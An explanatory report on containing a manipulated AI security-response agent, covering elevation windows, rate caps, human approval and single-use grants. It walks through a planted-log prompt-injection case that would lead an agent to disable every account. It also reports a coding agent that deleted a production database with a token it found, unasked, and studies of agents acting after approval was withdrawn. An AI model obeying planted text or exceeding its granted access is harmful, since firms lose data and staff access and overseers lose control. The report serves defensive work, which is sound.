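If the agent runs on the firm's own server, the analyst can also stop the program, which ends a manipulated agent's requests within seconds. But a thief who has copied a bearer token to another computer can keep using it until services refuse it.

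## How much harm can a manipulated agent do inside an elevation window?

At the rate Microsoft allows, a manipulated agent could disable all 2,000 accounts in the hypothetical firm in less than two minutes, so a five-minute elevation window would allow the same lockout as an eight-hour one. A shorter window helps when the agent works slowly, but a cap on how many accounts it can disable usually helps more.

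### Estimating the harm

The estimate below is original arithmetic, not a published or tested model. It gives an upper limit on the number of harmful actions, so a real agent may take fewer, for instance if it detects signs of manipulation and stops.

Let *W* be the time left in the elevation window when the agent starts acting on the attacker's text. Let *D* be the time the firm takes to detect the attack, and *R* the revocation delay. The agent's exposure time *T* is then:

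*T* = the smaller of *W* and *D* + *R*

If the agent can reach *N* targets and take *r* actions a minute, the number of harmful actions *H* has this limit:

*H* ≤ the smaller of *N* and *r* × *T*

Suppose an agent with 30 minutes left in its window starts isolating one healthy machine a minute. The firm notices after 10 minutes, and the agent's requests start to fail 5 minutes later. The exposure time is 15 minutes, so the agent isolates at most 15 machines. If the window had closed after 10 minutes, the limit would have been 10 machines. With two hours left, the limit would still have been 15, because the firm would have stopped the agent before the window closed.

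*W* runs until requests actually fail, so it includes any time for which the agent's token outlasts the role.

### How fast an agent can act

The agent's tools affect its speed as much as the service does. If the agent has to call a tool separately for each account, the language model must write a new request every time. Assuming five seconds per request, it would disable 12 accounts a minute. If the tool accepts a list of accounts, or the agent can write and run a script, the main constraint is the service's rate limit.

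Microsoft lets one application make 3,000 changes to a firm's directory through Graph every two and a half minutes. Disabling an account counts as one change, so at the average rate of 20 a second, a script could disable 2,000 accounts in 100 seconds. It might finish sooner, because the limit applies to the total over the period and 2,000 is below it. Microsoft may also slow the script down before it reaches the limit if Microsoft's servers are busy.

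Isolation is slower. Microsoft limits Defender for Endpoint to 100 isolation requests a minute and 1,500 an hour. If the firm also has 2,000 machines, the agent can isolate 1,500 of them in the first 15 minutes. It then has to wait until the hour is up, and needs another five minutes for the last 500.

The table applies these rates to the three windows. It assumes the agent starts acting at the beginning of the window and loses access when the window ends. In the rows where the firm notices, it notices after 15 minutes and the revocation delay is 5 minutes.

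| Window | Exposure time | Accounts disabled one at a time | Accounts disabled by a script | Machines isolated by a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 hour, firm notices | 20 minutes | 240 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 8 hours, firm notices | 20 minutes | 240 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 hour, nobody notices | 1 hour | 720 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 8 hours, nobody notices | 8 hours | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

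If nobody notices what the agent is doing, shortening the window from eight hours to five minutes greatly reduces the harm when the agent disables accounts one at a time, but not when it can run a script. PIM's shortest role assignment is five minutes, and the script needs only a third of that. To limit the script to 100 accounts at its average speed, the firm would need a five-second window.

In a larger firm, the window matters again because the agent needs longer to disable every account. With 100,000 accounts, one application working at Microsoft's limit would need about 83 minutes. A five-minute window would stop it after roughly 6,000 accounts, which is still a serious outage. The attacker may also be able to manipulate several agents at once. Microsoft gives each application its own quota, up to a total of 18,000 changes every five minutes for the whole firm. Three agents with separate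 accounts could reach that total and disable all 100,000 accounts in about 28 minutes.

How long detection takes depends partly on the harm. A mass lockout during office hours soon produces phone calls, but one at three in the morning may go unnoticed until people start work. The agent's own records may not help much. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity produce audit logs that look legitimate and delay detection, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

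### Capping rates and targets

Microsoft's quotas are far higher than a responder normally needs. A firm with 40 employees gets the same quota of 3,000 directory changes as one with 40,000. Each firm therefore has to set its own, lower limits where the agent can't change them, such as in an elevation broker or the tool that sends the requests.

Suppose the responder rarely needs to disable more than four accounts in an incident, and the firm limits it to one a minute. A manipulated agent can then disable 5 accounts in a five-minute window. In a longer window, it can disable 20 if the firm stops it after 20 minutes, or 480 if nobody notices for eight hours. A rate limit mainly gives the firm time to notice. The Australian guidance recommends rate limits for a similar reason, to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones.

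A cap of ten accounts per incident limits the damage to ten accounts, even if nobody notices until morning. The cap reduces *N*, so the agent's speed and the length of the window don't matter. When a real attack affects more than ten accounts, the agent has to pass the rest to a person.

The firm has to decide when the cap resets. If it resets with each elevation window, an agent that opens back-to-back five-minute windows can disable 120 accounts an hour. If it resets with each incident, an attacker who triggers 50 alerts and plants text in all of them can get 500 accounts disabled. A daily cap across all incidents prevents both.

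The cap should also depend on which accounts the agent can disable. Disabling ten ordinary staff accounts may be a nuisance, but the firm could be paralysed if those ten belong to the only people who can undo the damage. The firm should not let the agent disable its emergency administrator accounts at all.

Defender lets a person isolate a machine only if they have access to it under the firm's device group settings, so the firm can restrict an analyst to the laptops in one office, for example. But Microsoft states this condition only for tokens obtained with a user's credentials. For an application, it lists only the permission to isolate machines. A responder that signs in as an application may therefore be able to isolate any machine in the firm, including servers. The firm should test this and, if necessary, have a broker check each machine against a list.

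Neither kind of limit helps much when one request can affect everyone. Microsoft allows only one request a second to the part of Graph that handles Conditional Access, far slower than 20 account changes a second, but a single Conditional Access policy can block sign-ins for every user. An agent with permission to write these policies could do that with its first request, so a responder that reads logs shouldn't have that permission.

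### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent made a single request that deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the outage lasted 30 hours.

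Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's computer and sent it with a request to delete the storage volume. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

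The agent in this case had valid access and did serious damage in nine seconds. Even someone watching could hardly have understood what was happening and withdrawn the token in that time. No attacker planted text, so the case isn't evidence of how easily an agent can be deceived.

Short-lived credentials might still have prevented the incident, because an expired token on the computer would have been useless. A narrower token might also have prevented it. Railway offers tokens for a single project or environment, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Both measures would have kept the agent from having the power to delete the database, whereas a time limit of minutes could not help once it had that power.

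Railway later recovered the data. Before the incident, anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to requests from programs and to the deletion of backups. An agent can still make the same mistake in nine seconds, but the firm now has two days to notice and undo it.

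Automated lockouts can also begin as soon as a program gets access. Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how a Microsoft process for handling leaked passwords blocked an account on a Saturday morning. Microsoft's systems had created the process's service principal in the customer's directory at about 5:00 a.m. that day. Microsoft appeared to have switched on a new feature that immediately started flagging accounts.

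### When the agent can renew its own access

The table allows the agent only one window. If the agent can request another as soon as the last one ends, and every request with a plausible reason succeeds, the length of the window drops out of the formula:

*T* = *D* + *R*

An agent with five-minute windows can then keep its role for eight hours by requesting it 96 times. If it disables accounts one at a time, it gets through 60 in the first window, 720 in the first hour and all 2,000 in under three hours. The firm has a record of 96 grants, each with a reason and an end time, but the agent had much the same power as it would with standing access.

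Even when renewal is automatic, short windows help once the firm has detected the attack. The firm can refuse the next request, and the current grant ends within five minutes if the token expires with it. This can shorten *R* considerably in a firm whose tokens would otherwise last an hour, but it doesn't reduce *D*, the time before anyone notices the attack.

The Australian guidance says firms should "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges". It also says agents shouldn't pass privileges on without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and the firm records who granted what to whom. Expiry times and records are useful, but they don't stop an agent that can request the privileges again.

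A check at each renewal limits the number of windows only if its result can differ from the previous one. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of catching the manipulation, independently of earlier checks. The agent then gets two windows on average, including the first, for a total of 10 minutes. But a check that relies on the same ticket or log entry will probably return the same result every time, so if the attacker's evidence passes once, it may pass all 96 times.

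The check therefore needs facts that the agent didn't supply. e2e-assure, a security monitoring company, describes one approach in its own product. The AI must list the log events behind its conclusion. The platform retrieves those events from the central log system and uses fixed rules to check whether they support the AI's claims. If they don't, the platform withholds the conclusion. The company doesn't use a second language model for this because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

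Such a check, like a broker's fixed rules, could catch the false note in the planted log entry but might miss staged activity. At renewal, the firm can also compare what the agent did in the last window with the alert it was handling. If the alert concerned one web server and the agent disabled 60 staff accounts, the broker should refuse to renew the agent's access.

A check that runs only at renewal is too late to stop a script that finishes in 100 seconds. The firm needs an equally good check on the first request, or a grant that covers only one exact action.

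### Why timing helps against theft more than deception

Suppose a firm replaces an administrator's standing access with elevation for five of the 168 hours in a week. An attacker who gets into the account at a random moment now has about a 3% chance of finding the role active, compared with 100% before.

The chance rises the longer the thief keeps access to the account. If the five hours are split into five separate one-hour windows, a thief with access for an hour has about a 6% chance of overlapping with one, while a thief with access for a week will almost certainly see the role become active. But waiting is risky because the firm may notice the intrusion or replace the credential.

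These figures assume that when a theft happens is unrelated to when the agent is elevated, but planted text reaches the agent during the investigation that triggers elevation.

If the alert workflow assigns the role before the agent starts reading, the chance that the role is active when the agent might act on an attacker's text is close to 100%, even though the firm may have cut the agent's privileged hours from 168 to 5 a week. If the agent has to request the role after reading the alert, the chance depends on whether the request succeeds, which the attacker's text can influence.

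The attacker can also try repeatedly, and each attempt that raises an alert opens a new elevation window. In the OpenSec tests described earlier, well-fitted text steered agents in 15 to 25% of cases. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts probably aren't fully independent, since a model that detects one version of a false note may detect similar ones.

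Just-in-time elevation still gives some protection when the agent reads planted text outside an incident. An agent that summarises the previous day's logs every morning doesn't need a response role for that task, so planted text in those logs can't make it disable accounts immediately. The danger returns if the agent copies the text into notes that it reads during a later incident. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping such notes out of response decisions, or at least by marking which parts came from outside.

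Someone who has stolen the agent's credentials can also avoid waiting for an elevation window by triggering an alert, perhaps with a burst of failed sign-ins, and using the role when the workflow activates it. The 3% figure is therefore too optimistic for any agent whose elevation an outsider can trigger. It fits a human administrator better, because outsiders find an administrator's work schedule harder to control.

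### Harm that remains after access ends

*H* counts actions, but their effects can last much longer than the access that allowed them. A manipulated agent that closes each new alert as it arrives stops hiding new activity when it loses access, but most other harm it can do lasts until someone repairs it.

| Harm | When the agent loses access | What repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Closed alerts | No more alerts close, but earlier ones stay closed | Reopening and reviewing them |
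| Disabled accounts | The accounts stay disabled | Restoring the right ones and waiting for services to accept them |
| Isolated machines | The machines stay isolated, and more may follow | Releasing them and checking for waiting requests |
| Deleted logs | The logs stay deleted | A separate copy, if the firm has one |
| New credentials or roles | The attacker can keep using them | Finding and removing every one |

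A script can re-enable 2,000 accounts as quickly as another script disabled them, but some may have been disabled before the attack because their owners had left, and others may really be compromised. Re-enabling them all could let former employees and intruders back in. The firm needs a reliable record of which accounts the agent changed and what state they were in beforehand. Even then, staff have to wait for each service to accept their restored accounts.

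Releasing machines is slower. Microsoft's *Release device from isolation API* lists the same limits as for isolation, 100 requests a minute and 1,500 an hour, so releasing 2,000 machines through the API takes at least 65 minutes. Microsoft also warns that a machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN (an encrypted connection to the firm's network) can't reach Defender's cloud service once isolated. It probably can't receive the release command either, so someone may have to repair it by hand.

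An isolation request may take effect long after the window closes. According to Red Canary's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Isolation Requests Fail*, Defender keeps retrying a request for up to three days if the machine is offline, and some other products retry indefinitely. If an agent requests isolation of an employee's laptop at 3:00 a.m. on Saturday, the laptop may lose its network connection when the employee opens it at 9:00 a.m. on Monday. By then the agent's role and token may have been gone for two days. The firm therefore has to look for pending requests as well as machines already isolated.

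Deleted evidence makes every other repair harder, because the firm may no longer be able to tell what the agent did or whether the original alert was real. The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security updates and has permission to change files throughout a firm's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance recommends that agents have no permission to change logs and that firms hold any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it. A responder needs to read logs but rarely needs to delete them, so this restriction rarely interferes with its work.

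New credentials and roles are the most dangerous lasting effect because they give the attacker access that doesn't depend on the agent. Compass Security's test agent, for example, made an ordinary account a Global Administrator. If an agent does this for an attacker's account, the account keeps that role even if defenders close the agent's elevation window, revoke its token and delete the agent.

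The March 2026 attack on the medical technology company Stryker shows how much an intruder can do with such an account. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites an unnamed source for the details. The attackers reportedly took over an administrator account for Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, and used it to create a new Global Administrator account, with which they erased almost 80,000 devices within hours. Stryker confirmed the attack, but the source's details are less certain.

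The timing is plausible under Microsoft's rate limits. An application can make 200 changes to Intune devices every 20 seconds, so erasing 80,000 devices would take about two and a quarter hours. The attackers may have used another route with different limits. This was theft rather than manipulation, but an agent that can create administrators could give an attacker the same starting point with one request.

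If an agent may have been deceived, the firm should list every credential, role and group membership that the agent created or changed while its window was open. It should also check what any new accounts did next, since they could have created more.

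## Does human approval stop a manipulated agent?

Human approval can stop a manipulated agent if the approver sees the exact action and can check the reason for it against evidence that the attacker didn't supply. An approver who grants a role for an hour can do neither. People also approve most of the agent requests they see, including some plainly dangerous ones, so a firm should rarely ask for approval and should make each request easy to check. The system that carries out the action must also confirm that the approval covers it and is still valid.

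### Approving a role or approving an action

In the attack through the planted log entry, a false note persuades the agent to disable 2,000 healthy accounts. Suppose the agent must first activate a role, and a person must approve the activation. The approver might see this:

```
Role:      Account response
Duration:  1 hour
Reason:    Response team confirms that intruders hold the passwords
           to many accounts. Procedure requires disabling them now.
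```

The request doesn't list any accounts, so it would look the same whether the agent planned to disable three or all 2,000, and approval permits either. At Microsoft's rate limits, a script could disable all 2,000 in the first two minutes of the hour.

The agent's stated reason doesn't help either, because it repeats the attacker's claim in different words. It also leaves out the best clue, that the claim arrived in the user-agent line of a web request, where no response team would report its findings.

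If the approver had to approve the action rather than the elevation, the request would list the accounts it would affect. Most approvers would probably stop at a list of 2,000 names that included their own.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes how European rules for online payments deal with a similar problem. The code that approves a payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and it stops working if either changes. Approving a role is more like letting someone make any payments they like for an hour.

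### Who describes the action

Showing the approver the action helps only if the description is accurate, and in many products the agent writes it. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as automated approvers. When the models read the agent's own description, they caught 30% of the bad requests. When a separate trusted program produced the description from the actual request, they caught 98%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled bad ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The researchers tested no people, so the figures show how much information the agent's description left out, not how often a human approver would notice a bad request.

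Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, built a similar program for agents that run commands on a computer. It reads the real command, works out its effects and shows them to the user. It then ties the approval to a hash of that command, so the agent can't swap in another one.

Weng tried the program on 1,330 documented ways to misuse ordinary software. It flagged 90% of them, but it identified the danger in only 405 cases and flagged the other 792 because it couldn't determine what the command did. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87% as impossible to inspect. Anyone who saw that warning on nearly every command would soon ignore it. A longer list of trusted software would reduce the warnings, but every misuse the program missed ran through software already on the list.

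A responder that picks from a fixed list of actions mostly avoids this difficulty. A request to isolate a laptop contains an action and a machine identifier, which a trusted program can display without interpreting anything. The difficulty returns if the responder can write and run its own scripts.

An accurate description doesn't show whether the action is justified. In the tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent's description differed from its request. In the log attack, the two can match because the agent is trying to disable 2,000 accounts and describes the action accurately. The approver then knows the size of the action but still has to check whether the stated reason is true.

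### What an approver can check

Each claim in the agent's request has a source that the attacker's note can't change:

| Claim in the request | Independent source | What the approver would find |
|---|---|---|
| The response team confirmed the theft | A call to the team, using a number from the firm's directory | Nobody confirmed it |
| Intruders hold the passwords | Records of successful sign-ins on the identity platform | No unusual sign-ins |
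| Many accounts are affected | The list of targets in the actual request | Every account in the firm |
| Procedure requires disabling them | The firm's written procedure | No such rule |

Any of these checks would expose the false note, but an approver who gets the request at three in the morning may not make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. A firm should therefore have its elevation broker fetch the sign-in records and put them beside the request, so the approver doesn't have to open another system.

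The request could also show where each detail came from. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking whether each protected part of an action comes from a source with the authority to set it. Logs don't have that authority, because attackers can write to them. A display built on this idea could warn the approver that the list of accounts came from an outside visitor's web request.

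### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

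The testers weren't working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than a firm's administrators would. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the planted command was plainly dangerous, while a convincing false incident note looks like a reason to act.

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. Most commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But 62% of users had switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in another Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and more experienced users gave the agent still more freedom.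 Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that people pay more attention to requests that they rarely see and that cover something they care about. The gap doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because some of them probably just want the work done differently.

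*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the log attack, in which 303 people did realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Technical experts often did worse because they concentrated on how the agent worked and trusted what it told them. The researchers concluded that a warning should interrupt the person's work and take little effort to verify.

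### Experts and security analysts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to it than the figures above suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on realistic tasks. Three of the nine that did also used experts on realistic tasks, but they found much weaker evidence of bias. Five of the other six used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome.

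*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 assessments in which pathologists and other medical experts decided whether a measurement was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's advice. In 38 of them, about 7%, the expert abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice. In another 29, good advice corrected an expert's mistake. Under time pressure, experts didn't follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

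These experts had formed their own judgement before they saw the advice. An approver who receives only the agent's conclusion has no earlier judgement to compare it with. A firm could copy the experiment by showing the approver the alert and sign-in records before the agent's proposal.

Training may matter too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. When the AI system gave wrong advice on an easy case, West Point participants had about 60% lower odds of following it than the public did, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

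There is little direct evidence on security analysts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) reported that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, and that frequent false alarms make operators perform worse. It also noted that few experiments had measured analysts' performance. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a suitable test with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it to future work. An experienced analyst with the right evidence may do much better than Anthropic's testers. Until someone measures this, a firm should test its own approvers by occasionally sending them a harmless fake request that they should refuse.

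### What approval adds

A human approver may know something that fixed rules miss, but adds little to an automated check if they see the same information and pay less attention. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A careful approver also helps the firm detect the attack. Suppose the firm shuts out the attacker the first time the approver catches a bad request. If the approver catches nine bad requests in ten, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting one approved before being shut out, however often they try. If the approver catches only 13.6%, the chance is about 86%.

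Approval also slows the agent down. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each account, the agent can disable at most ten accounts in five minutes, and all 2,000 would take nearly 17 hours of continuous review. A script can't speed this up because it has to wait for each answer. The delay applies only if the person approves actions one at a time, rather than activating a role or clicking a button that allows all later requests.

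Agents can also send more approval requests than a person can review carefully. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on these floods in any of the seven agent toolkits where they could measure it. Their own approval system limited requests, but floods still succeeded in 45 to 60% of trials with a simulated human approver. A firm should cap the number of open requests and block the agent after several refusals.

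Reviewing actions one at a time can hide their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. If an agent asks to disable ten accounts over an hour, each request may look reasonable to an approver who doesn't see that together the accounts belong to every administrator who could undo the damage. The approver should see what the agent has already done in the incident and how many similar accounts are left. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

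The firm must also decide which actions need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a policy of having the agent ask for help when its confidence is low. Low confidence is a poor trigger for a responder, because a convincing false note can make the agent confident. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval to disable any administrator's account, doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

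### Between approval and execution

Suppose an analyst approves the isolation of laptop LT-0417 at 3:04 a.m., then withdraws the approval a minute later after learning that a colleague is using the laptop to run a malware test. At 3:06 the agent sends the isolation request. The security product isolates the laptop because the agent's token and role are valid, and it doesn't check the approval, which is stored in a different system.

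Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to close this gap. The service that makes a change checks the approval again at the moment the change takes effect, as part of the same operation. An approval must meet five conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail for LT-0417 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval for this exact change is still in force | The analyst has withdrawn it |
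| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The security software has cleared the malware alert |
| Ready dependencies | Any step that had to come first is complete | The agent hasn't finished saving evidence from the laptop |
| Exact-effect binding | The request matches what the approver allowed | The request names a different laptop |
| Eligible path | The task making the request may still act | The firm has cancelled the investigation |

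A policy can leave out the second, third or fifth condition where it doesn't apply, but every policy needs a live grant and an exact match.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the fourth condition with two support tickets. An approval covers a change to ticket 42, but the agent requests a change to ticket 99. The approval hasn't expired and neither ticket has changed, so the request would pass a check for out-of-date information alone. The service must refuse it because nobody approved a change to ticket 99.

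One approval must also meet every condition by itself. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 when ticket 42 is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. A careless check might test separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches version 8. Both tests pass, but approval 3 is for the old version and approval 4 is no longer valid, so nobody has a valid approval to change version 8.

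These failures have happened in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for three AI agent products, whose makers have since fixed the flaws. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. One product, for example, let an approval to run something on one machine count for another. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it changed. In one of these, the agent could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are in agents generally.

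### Whether agents notice that an approval has gone

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents respect a change in their authority when nothing enforces it. Five models were given 18 simulated tasks and told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the environment withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

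| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests. Without a signal, all five models mostly went ahead. In some cases they could have discovered the change by rereading the data, but they often didn't. A prompt notice almost solved the problem for the three strongest models. The status tool helped much less, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models often didn't use it.

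A firm should therefore notify its responder when someone withdraws an approval, but it can't rely on the notice. The models in this test were trying to follow the rule, while a manipulated agent may treat the notice as a mistake, particularly if the attacker told it to expect one.

A second experiment put the check in the service. Agents fixed bugs in a software project and then tried to publish the result after the environment silently withdrew approval to publish to the live system. When the service didn't check the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published all 12 of their unauthorized versions. When the service used commit-time authorization, they published none, while all 12 authorized versions in a separate set of runs went through. After the refusals, the agents used a separately approved test system in 11 of 12 cases and stopped in the other. The two weaker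 models rarely got as far as publishing.

The result for the protected service is partly built in, since the service refuses any change that breaks its rule. The experiment is more useful as evidence that capable agents don't catch these cases themselves, and that a refusal need not disrupt their work. In a separate test of two connected services, Santos-Grueiro's program added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

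The check can also be too strict. In one set of tests, each approval depended on the entire contents of a ticket, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read caused a refusal. If an approval to isolate a laptop depended on its whole record, a routine update to the laptop's last-seen time could block an urgent response. The firm should list only the facts that matter to the approval, such as the malware alert still being open.

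### A single-use grant for one machine

A single-use grant is permission to perform one exact action once. It fits a response action well, because the firm usually knows which machine it wants to isolate. Course slides from UT Austin make the same point about software releases, where "approve deployment" isn't specific enough, and recommend showing the approver the targets, timing and preconditions. A grant for LT-0417 might look like this:

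```
{
  "operation": "isolate_machine",
  "machine_id": "7f3ac2...91e0",
  "machine_name": "LT-0417",
  "alert": 58213,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T03:15:00Z",
  "uses": 1,
  "preconditions": { "alert_open": true, "isolated": false }
}
```

The grant includes a permanent identifier because names can change. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses "stale consent" for cases in which an approved request later has a different effect. For example, if the firm gives the name LT-0417 to a replacement laptop, a grant that contained only the name could let the agent isolate the wrong machine. Similarly, an approval to disable "everyone in the contractors group" could cover many more people an hour later.

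The firm probably can't add these checks to a security product it buys, but it can put them in an elevation broker that sends the isolation request itself:

1. The broker reads the machine's identifier from the detection system and shows the proposed action to the approver.
2. If the person approves, the broker stores the grant with one use remaining.
3. When the agent asks to proceed, the broker checks the expiry time and preconditions again.
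4. The broker marks the use as spent, then sends the isolation request.
5. If the agent asks again under the same approval, the broker refuses.

A manipulated agent with this grant can isolate LT-0417 once. With a one-hour role that allows isolation, it could isolate up to 1,500 machines.

The broker has to record which approvals have been used, not just which tokens. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves a $500 payment once. The agent uses its single-use token and the payment succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent then tries again with a new token issued for the same approval, and the user pays $1,000 even though each token was used only once.

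Agents often repeat requests in this way. Xu and colleagues tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions whose outcome was unclear. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when a confirmation went missing and 46% after a timeout. Their solution is to keep a lasting record of each approval and its remaining uses. This added an average delay of 0.92 milliseconds and prevented every duplicate in their tests, provided that the receiving service could recognise a repeated request by its identifier.

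Repeating an isolation request can cut off a laptop that an analyst has examined and released since the first request. Repeats can also break the limit when an approval covers a fixed number of actions, such as disabling any three accounts from a list. If the agent could get a new token after every unclear reply, it could disable more than three.

An analyst may also withdraw approval before an offline laptop is isolated. The broker checks the grant when it sends the request, but Defender may keep trying to isolate the laptop for up to three days. One of the 17 advisories describes a similar flaw, in which a queued action ran after the firm had tightened its policy. The broker should therefore cancel any pending isolation when the grant expires or the analyst withdraws approval.

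A withdrawal may also arrive too late when separate services handle the approval and the action. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation, which the service making the change uses up. The reservation can remain valid after someone withdraws the approval, but only until it expires. In one test with 16 simultaneous workers changing different targets, ten-second reservations were long enough for every request. An agent could therefore lose its permission within seconds, much sooner than with an ordinary hour-long token.

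### When the approver has been misled

All these checks confirm that the agent does what the approver allowed, but they can't correct an approval based on false information. *Same Action, Different Justification* describes the same limit in its system for tracing who authorized an action, where a valid chain of authority doesn't show that the content passed along it is true.

Xu and colleagues tested how much their system depends on accurate records of where each piece of text came from. With accurate records, it allowed no unsafe actions in 9,584 test cases. When they changed the records so that outside text appeared to come from the user, it allowed 9,020. The part that counted approvals worked correctly throughout, but with the altered records the system enforced what the attacker wanted.

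An attacker who knows that an approver will check the sign-in records can create sign-ins for the approver to find. Suppose the attacker has stolen the passwords of ten ordinary employees and signs in to each account from an unusual country. The attacker also plants a note claiming that the intruders came in through the accounts of the firm's two database administrators, and signs in to those as well. The broker displays genuine records, and the approver reads them carefully and correctly concludes that all 12 accounts are compromised. Disabling the accounts is the right response to the evidence, but it also locks out the two administrators, whom the attacker wanted out of the way while stealing the database.

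The approver could still notice that the administrators will be needed tonight and arrange cover for them before approving. If the approver approves without doing this, the agent disables the 12 accounts on the list, but it can't disable any others without asking again.

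## What does an incident responder lose when standing access is removed?

Every check on a request for privilege gives an intruder more time. An automatic check adds seconds, which hardly matter, but waiting for a person's approval can take hours. Removing standing access also makes the responder depend on the identity platform during an attack, when that platform may be down or under the intruder's control. These losses justify leaving a few small, urgent actions permanently available, as long as the responder can't repeat them across the whole firm.

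### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. For criminal groups, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the 2024 average as 48 minutes.

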